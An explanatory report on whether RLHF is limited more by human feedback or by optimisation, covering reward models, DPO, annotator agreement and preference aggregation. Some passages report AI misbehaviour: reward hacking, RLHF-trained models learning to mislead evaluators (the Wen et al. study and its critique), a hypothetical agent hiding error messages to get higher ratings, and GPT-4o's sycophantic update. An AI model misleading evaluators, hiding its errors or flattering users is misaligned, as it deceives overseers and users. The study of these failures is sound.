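# What limits RLHF: human feedback or reinforcement learning optimisation?

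## How RLHF works and what would count as its bottleneck

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People choose the better of two responses to the same prompt. A second model learns to predict those choices and uses its predictions to score responses. A training algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses score well. Developers use RLHF when nobody can write down a rule for a good answer but most people can recognise the better of two.

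RLHF became widely known through OpenAI's ChatGPT and is now used alongside other methods. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists three kinds of training that developers apply to a model once it has learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate example answers. Preference fine-tuning, where RLHF dominates, adjusts it to people's preferences. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains it on problems, such as mathematics and coding, whose answers a program can check.

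Models trained with RLHF can still flatter users, pad their answers or confidently state falsehoods. These faults could have several causes. The people comparing responses may have preferred the wrong one, there may have been too few comparisons, or the training algorithm may have made poor use of an accurate reward score. Each problem needs a different remedy, and a developer with a limited budget has to choose between them.

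### One prompt through the pipeline

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and 1,500 people in 75 countries. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One response was "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that the user should check recent sources. The user preferred the second response.

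Ordinary RLHF takes both responses from the same model, whereas PRISM took them from different models. That model has already been through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate good answers that people wrote to a set of prompts. The fine-tuned model is called the reference model, and its probability of giving response y to prompt x is π_ref(y|x). Every later step measures change from π_ref.

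The developer draws two responses, y₁ and y₂, from the reference model and asks a person to compare them. To learn anything general from the choice, the developer needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( k · [u(x, y₁) − u(x, y₂)] ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here u is the target utility, the quality that the comparison is meant to measure, and k is how strongly differences in u affect the person's choices. With k = 1, a response better by one unit wins 73% of the time, and one better by three units wins 95%. At k = 0, the person chooses at random.

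A developer could in principle ask people about every response that the model produces during training. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the practical reason for not doing so: training samples responses in massive numbers, and asking people about them in real time costs too much. A reward model therefore stands in for the people. It is usually a language model whose output layer the developer has replaced with one that produces a single number, r(x, y). Training chooses the r that makes the recorded choices most probable, by minimising the loss

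L(r) = −E[ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) ]

where y_w is the winning response, y_l the losing one, and E the average over the dataset. The fitted result is r̂, the proxy reward. For the South African prompt, each pass over the data pushes the score of the Ramaphosa answer up and that of the Zuma answer down, and the push weakens as the gap between them grows.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same number to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change it. The scale of the scores matters, and it depends partly on the people giving the feedback. If they follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, then with unlimited data r̂ approaches k · u plus a constant for each prompt, so people with sharper judgement (larger k) produce rewards on a larger scale.

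Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set the pattern for this recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which describes how they trained InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. They hired about 40 contractors and used some 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning, the last set without any human labels. To get more from each reading of a prompt, they had labellers rank four to nine responses, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. Their reward model had 6 billion parameters and their largest language model 175 billion. The labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size. Most of the comparisons used responses from models that had only had supervised fine-tuning, and few used responses from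 models that had begun reinforcement learning.

### The objective and its exact solution

The last stage changes the language model, which at this point goes by the name of the policy, π. The goal is a high proxy reward, less a charge for moving away from the reference model:

J(π) = E[ r̂(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average is over prompts and the policy's responses. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they differ more. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. The penalty is there because the reward model learned from responses like those of the reference model, and nobody has checked its scores on other kinds of responses.

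This objective has an exact solution. For any reward r, the best policy is

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

The policy π_r gives each response its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward and divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. This policy is optimal because the objective for a single prompt can be rewritten as β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r). Only the second term depends on π, and it reaches its maximum of zero exactly when π equals π_r.

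In the formula, a smaller β gives differences in reward a larger effect. If one response scores one unit above another, the solution multiplies the reference model's odds of the first over the second by about 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A response that has zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, whatever its reward.

Nobody can compute this policy directly for a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible text. Developers either approximate the policy or use methods that avoid having to compute it. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes those that score higher than expected more probable. PPO limits how far a single update can move the policy, because large updates tend to make training unstable.

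Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the formula for the reward instead, which gives r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). When they put this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss, Z(x) cancelled, since both responses answer the same prompt. What remained was a loss that trains the policy straight from the comparisons:

L_DPO(π) = −E[ log σ( β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] ) ]

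Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore needs no separate reward model and generates no responses during training.

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. Because it does not train the policy, its results reflect the reward model without any faults introduced by PPO. However, it has to generate n responses for every question a user asks.

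### What "bottleneck" should mean

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to sort the failures of RLHF by stage in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They divided the problems among the human feedback, the reward model and the policy, with a short extra list for training the reward model and policy jointly. They labelled a problem "tractable" if better methods within RLHF could solve it, and "fundamental" if solving it would take a method that is no longer RLHF.

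They list ten problems with human feedback and call four of them fundamental, including that people cannot judge difficult work well and that a fluent model can mislead them. They list five problems with the reward model, four of them fundamental, including trying to represent a diverse society with a single score. They also list six problems with the policy, two of them fundamental, and two with joint training, both of which they consider tractable.

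Those numbers do not amount to a ranking, because a tractable problem may do more damage than a fundamental one. Casper and colleagues call the distinction between fundamental and tractable problems soft. Some of their classifications are also debatable. For example, they list reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in its reward, under the reward model, although it requires both a flawed reward and an effective optimiser.

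A more useful definition of the bottleneck is the stage whose improvement would raise target utility most, given the cost of improving it and the state of the other stages. For example, a developer with a fixed budget could spend it on more careful annotators, more comparisons or a better-tuned training run. The option that would raise target utility most identifies that developer's current bottleneck, which may change once the money is spent. Gains in proxy reward do not count, because a policy can score higher while its answers get worse.

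### Four differences that add up to the shortfall

Applying that definition requires a way to estimate how much utility each stage loses. The split below is a bookkeeping device, not a standard result. It uses five policies, where U(π) is the average target utility of policy π's responses, without subtracting a KL penalty.

The ideal policy always gives the best possible response and achieves U_max. The policy π_u exactly solves the penalised objective when the reward is the target utility. The policy π_∞ exactly solves it for r_∞, the reward that a sufficiently flexible reward model would learn from unlimited labels of the same kind, from the same people. The policy π_r̂ exactly solves it for the reward model that the developer actually has. The policy π_end is the one that training produces.

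Each step from one policy to the next replaces something ideal with something real, and the four changes in utility add up to the total shortfall. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the model has three possible answers to the question about South Africa: a plain one that names Ramaphosa, a padded one that names him and adds caveats, and a wrong one that names Zuma. The reference model gives these answers with probabilities of 30%, 20% and 50%. Their target utilities are 2, 1 and 0, because the user only wanted the name.

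The annotators, however, favour padding, so unlimited labels from them would give rewards of 1, 2 and 0. Because few comparisons include the wrong answer, the fitted reward model scores it 1 instead of 0. The training algorithm then reaches only an even mixture of the reference model and the exact solution.

| Difference | Definition | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of staying near the reference model | U_max − U(π_u) | 0.47 | 0.13 |
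| Target error | U(π_u) − U(π_∞) | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| Estimation error | U(π_∞) − U(π_r̂) | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Optimiser error | U(π_r̂) − U(π_end) | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Total shortfall | U_max − U(π_end) | 1.17 | 1.14 |

At β = 1, the KL penalty appears to be the largest source of the loss. If β is halved while the annotators, the reward model and the half-finished training stay the same, most of the loss comes from the annotators' preference for padding, though the total hardly changes. A lower β lets the policy move further towards what the reward favours, which reduces the loss from the penalty and increases the loss from a wrong reward.

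When β is very large, all the exact solutions approach the reference model, so target error and estimation error vanish and almost the entire shortfall comes from staying near that model. As β approaches zero, the loss from staying near the reference model disappears, provided that model gives the best response some probability, and the solution depends only on which response has the highest score.

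Any of the differences can be negative except the utility lost by staying near the reference model, because π_u maximises utility minus the KL penalty, and another policy can have more utility if it incurs a larger penalty. If β is again 1 and the annotators have no taste for padding but choose with sharpness k = 2, the reward they would give is twice the target utility, which has the same effect as halving β. Average utility rises from 1.53 to 1.87, so the target error is −0.34.

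Optimiser error is negative when a flawed reward model causes a better optimiser to produce a worse policy. Suppose the fitted reward model had mistakenly given the wrong answer a score of 3. At β = 0.5, the exact solution would have an average utility of 0.07, while the policy that got only halfway to that solution would have 0.44.

Estimation error here includes everything that goes wrong in fitting, whether from too few comparisons or too small a reward model. It also includes errors on responses unlike those in the data. Liu and colleagues stress this danger, since accuracy on the old responses does not guarantee accuracy on those the optimised policy will favour. DPO's optimiser error is zero by construction, because its policy is always the exact solution for the reward it implies, so any fault in its training counts as estimation error.

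The sizes also depend on the order of the steps. For instance, measuring the optimiser against the true utility would give it a different error from the one in the table.

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) gives the closest published breakdown to the one used here. It splits a policy's suboptimality into concentration, generalisation and optimisation error. Concentration error is the gap between the best value of the objective on the sampled data and its best expected value. Generalisation error is the gap between the policy's performance on that data and its true expected performance. Optimisation error is how far training stopped from a stationary point. As defined, none of these covers labels that measure the wrong thing, so this report treats target error separately.

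Researchers cannot fill in such a table for real people because u is unobserved, but they can come much closer in a simulation that uses a fixed scoring model in place of the human.

### The rival views

Many researchers look first for the bottleneck in the feedback. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) shows that even infinite, noiseless preference data, gathered on the policy's current responses, can rule out a nearly optimal result. Since such data leave no estimation error from scarcity or noise, the loss comes from the form of the feedback, because a comparison records which response is better but not by how much.

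Casper and colleagues give a simple example in which responses of type A are always worth 1 to the evaluator. Responses of type B are worth 10, but the evaluator notices this only 40% of the time and otherwise rates them at 0. B's average rating is 4, yet A wins 60% of the comparisons. Collecting more comparisons only strengthens the wrong conclusion that A is better.

This is a strong argument about what can happen, but a weaker one about what usually happens. Zhao and colleagues find that the damage falls mainly on robust strategies, a class that includes most reasoning behaviours, such as backtracking from a mistake. They contrast these with instruction-following and safety training, where RLHF has a record of success that includes InstructGPT's results.

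The argument that optimisation is the bottleneck rests on tests in which the reward is known to be correct. Rafailov and colleagues ran one in 2023. They trained GPT-2-large, a small model even then, to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and used a sentiment classifier's scores as the true reward. Across 22 training runs, they plotted the true reward each method reached against its KL divergence from the reference model. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO was trained on the classifier's scores, which removed both target error and estimation error.

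The gap between the two curves is therefore a minimum estimate of how far PPO fell short of the exact solution. It comes from one narrow task and particular implementations of PPO, so we cannot conclude from it that optimiser error would still dominate if fallible people supplied the reward. Liu and colleagues list the compute PPO needs and the delicate tuning of its KL penalty among its drawbacks. If such faults are easy to fix, the optimiser could be the bottleneck even where its error is modest.

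A more sceptical position is that the question cannot be answered without considering how the stages interact. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers theoretical support. It compares two-stage RLHF with DPO under unlimited data and perfect optimisation, varying only what the models can represent. When the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy cannot represent the best policy, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and in some cases strictly better. The ranking reverses when the policy can represent the best policy but the reward model cannot represent the true reward. If both models fall short, either method can do better. The paper's performance measure subtracts the KL penalty, so it is not the target utility, but it still shows that the merit of one component depends on the defects of another.

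The stages also affect each other during training. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) derives conditions under which the same policy update that exploits an imperfect reward model also produces responses that are especially informative for correcting it. These conditions are local, but where they hold, a more aggressive optimiser can improve the reward model if someone labels the responses it produces. The stages are also hard to evaluate separately. Casper and colleagues point out that developers usually judge a reward model by training a policy on it and looking at the results, which also depend on the optimiser.

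Human feedback and optimisation interact, so neither accounts for a fixed share of RLHF's limits, just as neither length nor width accounts for a fixed share of a rectangle's area. It is still possible to compare the effects of changing each one. If a plot is two metres by ten, extending the short side by a metre adds ten square metres, while extending the long side by a metre adds only two, and a farmer can weigh each gain against the cost of fencing. Finding the bottleneck of an RLHF system requires the same kind of comparison, and the result depends on the system's current annotators, reward model, algorithm and β.

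## What annotators' judgements capture and what they miss

To get better human feedback, a developer can buy more labels or change how people produce them. Which helps more depends on whether the errors in the labels are random or systematic. Random error varies from one judgement to the next, as when a tired annotator clicks the wrong button. Systematic error skews most judgements in the same direction, as when annotators treat a confident tone as a sign of accuracy.

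Suppose annotators judge independently and each picks the better of two responses with probability p. If p is 70%, the majority of five annotators is right 84% of the time, and the majority of 25 is right 98% of the time. If the worse response looks better to most people and p is only 40%, the majority of 25 is right 15% of the time.

In the earlier breakdown of the shortfall, systematic error counts as target error. Random error mostly adds to estimation error, because a reward model needs more labels to reach the same accuracy when the labels are noisy. Random error also lowers k, the sharpness of people's choices, but a developer can offset this by lowering β.

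### From hiring to the rating scale

Professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular language models, according to Lambert's textbook. These workers are not the users. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged the problem with InstructGPT, whose labellers had only the prompt from which to infer what its sender wanted. If one labeller misreads an ambiguous prompt by chance, a second label helps. If most labellers misread it the same way, it doesn't. (Labellers can also disagree because they hold different values, which raises the separate problem of how to pool their judgements.)

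The instructions given to annotators can introduce a systematic error. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user when comparing responses for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness when evaluating the finished models, because those were what the researchers really cared about. The reward model therefore learned different priorities from those used in the final evaluation, and more training labels would not have corrected the mismatch.

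Other instructions leave more to the individual labeller. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes an OpenAI project that trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Its instructions listed six qualities of a good summary in rough order of importance and told labellers that they would learn to weigh them through practice. The researchers ran a chat room, held office hours and showed labellers where they disagreed. They also had labellers write down what each summary seemed to mean before reading the original post, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had read the post might have missed.

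The project paid its labellers by the hour, but kept only those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Hurrying causes careless mistakes, which average out. It also makes people rely on shortcuts, such as trusting long, confidently written text. Hurried people tend to use the same shortcuts, so the resulting errors are less likely to average out.

Some pairs are much harder to judge than others. In the summarisation project, the weakest labellers agreed with researchers about 65% of the time when they compared two samples from one trained policy. The best labellers reached about 85% when they compared a model's summary with a human-written one. Lambert recommends collecting comparisons on responses from the model in training, and people are often least consistent on these comparisons.

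Annotators usually mark their choice on a scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers often reduce this to a plain win or loss before training on it. If they keep the strength of the preference, the training data also reflects annotators' habits in using the scale. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents a large open dataset from NVIDIA, reports that annotators on its multilingual tasks chose "slightly better" more often than annotators on other tasks. The multilingual annotators worked for a different vendor, and the paper suggests that the vendor for the other tasks may have trained its staff, perhaps unintentionally, to express stronger preferences.

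A forced choice also cannot record that both responses are acceptable. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, had 20 Malaysians mark responses as acceptable or not, with three people judging the same three responses to each of 107 prompts. At least two responses won majority acceptance on 79% of the prompts, but this would have happened on about 80% if participants had accepted responses at random at their overall rate of 65%. Participants' written reasons are better evidence that more than one response had real support.

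Annotators' judgements also depend on how the question is worded. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites evidence that people's preferences can be inconsistent across types of feedback.

### What agreement can show

Researchers usually check label quality by measuring how often people agree, and the early figures were low. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), another OpenAI study, the researchers agreed with each other on the best of four texts about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with hired labellers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries.

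Labellers in the 2020 summarisation project had closer supervision and only two options to choose from. They agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, or about 95% if they had discussed the comparison. For InstructGPT in 2022, Ouyang and colleagues measured 72.6% agreement among the labellers who produced the training data and 77.3% among a separate, unscreened group.

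Random error alone could produce much of this disagreement. Labellers in the summarisation project agreed with each other 72% of the time. Suppose everyone has the same chance p of picking the summary that most people prefer. Two people then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 72% agreement implies that p is about 83%. At that rate, the majority of three labellers should match a researcher's choice 78% of the time. The measured figure was 77%, up from 72% for a single labeller. The calculation assumes that all pairs of summaries are equally hard to judge, which is false, and it cannot detect mistakes that labellers and researchers share.

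People also disagree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, had ten participants repeat earlier comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons, the rate expected of people who favour one response with 80% probability each time. Judgements of "slightly better" were so unstable that the researchers tested their models only on judgements of "much better".

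Some recent datasets report much higher agreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* gives a weighted Cohen's kappa above 0.8 for every part of its data, but that number is not comparable with InstructGPT's 72.6%. Cohen's kappa is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each annotator uses each answer. The weighted version penalises large disagreements more than near misses.

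Kappa can also be very low when people almost always agree. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a chatbot should apply a user's stored preferences, two annotators checked 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all of them and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but two people accepting items at those rates would be expected to agree just as often by chance, so kappa was zero.

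Pooled judgements are more stable than any single annotator's. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its data into random halves and estimated people's preferences from each. The split-half reliability was 0.975 when the interface labelled the advertisements and 0.966 when it didn't. Such averages contain little random error, but they would be just as stable if the advertisements had misled everyone in the same way.

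Agreement therefore cannot show that the labels measure what the developer wants to measure, a property called validity. Having the people whose labels trained a model also evaluate it has the same weakness. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* warned in 2019 that such a test shows only that training has fitted the model to those people's judgements. Checking validity requires evidence from outside the labelling process, such as the results of running a program or the judgement of an expert with unlimited time.

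### Whether there is a preference to measure

People sometimes answer questions on which they have no opinion. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse found that many survey respondents, asked the same political question months apart, gave essentially random answers. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that much preference data has the same flaw. They separate genuine preferences from "non-attitudes", which people produce only because the task requires an answer, and "constructed preferences", which people form on the spot from whatever stands out. They also identify measurement artefacts, such as answers from people who misread the task.

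Their first evidence comes from PRISM, whose participants scored responses on a numerical scale. Among 683 pairs of nearly identical items that the same person had scored, 20% differed by at least 15 points. The researchers then examined 44 cases in which someone had given clearly different scores to exactly the same response. One participant had scored a routine reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classed 57% of the cases as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. These percentages don't measure how common inconsistency is, because the researchers classified only inconsistent cases.

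Their other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful requests are, from 0 to 100. On three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If less consistent annotators also tend to be more lenient, collecting more labels will not average out the effect of their inconsistency.

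Defenders of preference data can reply that both datasets contain scores, whereas most reward models learn from comparisons. If an annotator scores everything 20 points higher than yesterday, the shift doesn't affect which of two responses they prefer when comparing them side by side. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such comparisons can be more direct, and that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

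The link between consistency and severity may also be an artefact of the rating scale. Someone who rates nearly every request close to 100 will look very consistent, because the scale leaves no room for large differences. If so, removing inconsistent annotators may keep severe annotators rather than accurate ones.

Defenders can also point to statistical models that give unreliable annotators less weight. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that a single noise model does not distinguish people who have no view from people whose view depends on context, although only the second group's judgements contain information. They leave open whether filtering would improve a trained reward model. Among the older studies, only the 2020 summarisation project tested this directly. Leaving out low-confidence labels made its reward model less accurate, and leaving out labellers with poor agreement did not help.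 However, the project measured accuracy by how well the model predicted more human labels, so the test could not have detected an error that most labellers shared.

### An experiment on misleading answers

Stable, careful judgements can still be wrong in a way that training exploits. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks with known correct answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs, which counted as correct only if they passed every test, with an average of 34 tests per problem.

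The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For the reading questions, they tried one reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of only 2.4 simple tests.

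Thirty-five experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience then judged answers from before and after RLHF, without being told which were which. The readers had three minutes for each answer and the students had ten. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
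| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. With the first reward model, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance on two-choice questions. They had not become careless, since readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF.

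In a further run, Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead. The model gave more correct answers, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. The optimiser could evidently make progress with a good reward.

Later work has weakened the case that the study represents normal RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. The training code had cut the reading passages so short that the model usually could not have found the right answer, and the reward models scored its arguments without being given any of the passage. When they repeated the Chatbot Arena experiment with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose along with the reward.

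When Chandna and colleagues reintroduced the cuts, accuracy fell sharply, but it still did not decline during training as it had in the original set-up, so the choice of model or prompt must have mattered too. The original team argued that the missing passages were realistic because people in a hurry cannot check a long text either. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations, the experiment with the other reward model or the full programming experiment.

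Their correction changes the explanation of the effect as well as its size. A reward model that isn't given the passage cannot learn to score true answers higher, even from perfect labels. Some of the apparent human error therefore came from fitting the reward model, and the study can't show how much each contributed. It is still good evidence that a policy can learn to satisfy a weak check in a way that people also fail to catch.

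### What evaluators cannot see

Even attentive programming evaluators could judge everything they saw correctly and still approve the worse program. In one example from Wen and colleagues, the evaluator approved the program written after RLHF, which passed every test the evaluator thought to write but only 27% of the full set. The earlier program failed the evaluator's first test, though it passed 58% of the full set.

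Under partial observability, people reward what they can see of a response and its effects, and fill in the rest with assumptions. Suppose an AI agent repairs software and succeeds 60% of the time. If it displays all error messages, an evaluator who scores successes 1 and failures 0 gives it 0.6 on average. If it hides them, every repair looks the same, and an evaluator who assumes that 80% of repairs without visible errors have worked will score each one 0.8. Training then favours hiding the errors, even though no more repairs succeed. Adding evaluators who see the same screen would not correct the mistake.

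An evaluator who knew how often the quiet repairs worked would score them 0.6, which would remove the advantage of hiding errors. But a reward model learns from people's earlier judgements, perhaps made when a lack of error messages was a good sign. Partial observability can also distort honest work by leading evaluators to reward long displays of checking that the user doesn't need to read.

### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

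Ordinary users see an answer's tone at once but may learn only much later whether its advice was good. OpenAI encountered this problem in April 2025, after it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April, changed the model's system prompt two days later and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

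OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with memory changes and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User ratings could favour agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the shift towards flattery.

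OpenAI's tests also missed the failure. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the user results. Those results were not an independent check on the reward, because the reward also came from users' approval.

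The case shows that user approval can mislead a large developer even when it is only one reward among several. It is unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings, since OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the ratings while keeping the other changes. OpenAI also chose how much weight to give each signal, so the same ratings might have done little harm if they had counted for less. The company still considered them useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong.

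The timing of the ratings may have mattered as much as who gave them. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first statement, in which OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback" and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Asking users again after a week might reveal advice that felt good but turned out badly, which collecting more ratings at the end of each answer would not.

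### AI annotators and separate ratings

Many developers now replace some or all of their human annotators with language models, partly because of cost. Lambert puts the price of a smaller data contract at about $500,000, and says many teams new to RLHF rely on AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead.

AI annotators are also more consistent than people. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) compared people's repeated judgements of 50 research articles with those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic. The model reproduced its own judgements more reliably than the people did, but the paper warns that it may also have reproduced the same bias each time. Asking the same model again removes little of its systematic error.

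Agreement with people is a better test, though the result depends on which people are asked. In *HREF* (2024), an instruction-following benchmark, human annotators agreed with the other annotators 67.0% of the time on average. The best automatic method, built on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, reached 69.4%. An automatic judge can score higher than individual annotators by making fewer careless mistakes, even if it shares every bias that most of them have.

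*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two locally run AI judges with nine people whose ratings had an average correlation of 0.967. According to the paper, the people varied so little that random human error is unlikely to explain any large disagreement with the judges.

AI judges can also favour the response they read first, longer responses and text that resembles their own. Showing the judge each pair in both orders cancels much of the order bias but not the other two, which don't depend on order. If one model labels a whole dataset, its biases affect every comparison, whereas the individual biases of a thousand people partly cancel out.

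A model can read a long passage in seconds or run dozens of tests, which helps catch errors that hurried people miss. Wen and colleagues discuss using models to help human evaluators by criticising answers or writing tests, but note that few studies had tried this on subtle, misleading errors.

Developers can also ask annotators to rate each quality separately instead of giving one overall preference. The 2020 summarisation project had annotators score coherence, accuracy and coverage as well as overall quality, and described what a score of 1, 4 or 7 meant. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a related proposal from 2022 to collect a preference for each of several written rules.

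Separate ratings address differences in how annotators interpret a criterion, which repeated questioning cannot detect. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Both may give perfectly consistent answers while judging different things.

However, splitting up the question does not make every part easy to answer. A separate rating for correctness does not help an annotator who cannot tell whether a program works. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to rate how similar pairs of responses were, and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.606 for similarity of form, 0.373 for overall similarity and 0.329 for similarity of meaning. These were not preference judgements, but the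 same difficulty is likely to arise with preferences, since style is easier to see than substance.

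## Turning many people's comparisons into one score

Even if annotators never made mistakes, a developer could lose information in two ways when turning their choices into one score per response. A comparison shows which response someone prefers but not how strongly. And when people want different things, a score fitted to all their choices together can favour a response that gives them less utility on average. Both losses count as target error in the earlier breakdown.

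### Order without strength

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the first problem with a model that has three strategies for answering and receives three queries. The model cannot tell the queries apart, so it must use the same strategy for all of them. Here is their example with specific numbers:

| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
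| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 3 |

C is the best strategy overall, although it doesn't rank first on any query. An annotator comparing answers one query at a time ranks A above C and C above B on the first two queries, and reverses that order on the third. The Borda count, a voting rule, gives a strategy one point for each rival it beats on each query, so A wins with 4 points. Standard RLHF also picks A, because a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks options by their Borda count, as the derivation below shows.

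Switching to another voting rule would not solve the problem. If C earned only 0.1 on every query, its total would be 0.3, the lowest of the three, yet every comparison would stay the same. An algorithm that uses only comparisons cannot distinguish the two cases, so it will pick the wrong strategy in at least one of them.

Zhao and colleagues' result on unlimited, error-free comparisons extends this argument to any training algorithm. They treat a language model as a router that sends each query to one of m strategies learned in pretraining, and assume that further training changes only the routing. They show that for any such model and any algorithm, there is a utility function for which the trained model falls short of the best possible routing by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of m.

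To see where the square root comes from, suppose there are 100 strategies and ten equal groups of queries that the router cannot tell apart. Each group ranks a different strategy first. Any algorithm uses at least one of these ten strategies no more than 10% of the time. Suppose the group that ranks that strategy first gains 1 from it and almost nothing from any other, while all other queries gain about 0.01 from every strategy. Always using that strategy would earn about 0.109 per query. The algorithm earns at most 0.019, nearly six times less, and it could not have learned from the comparisons which group had so much to gain.

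The theorem guarantees that for each model some damaging utility function exists, but not that anyone's actual preferences resemble it. Nobody knows how many strategies a real language model has.

The result also depends on the router's limited ability to distinguish queries. If it could recognise the third query in the table, it could use B there and A elsewhere, for a total of 3, and comparisons would be enough to teach it this. The loss therefore comes from the combination of the feedback format and this limitation. Zhao and colleagues argue that real models share the limitation, since a model often can't predict whether a maths problem needs a cautious or a direct approach.

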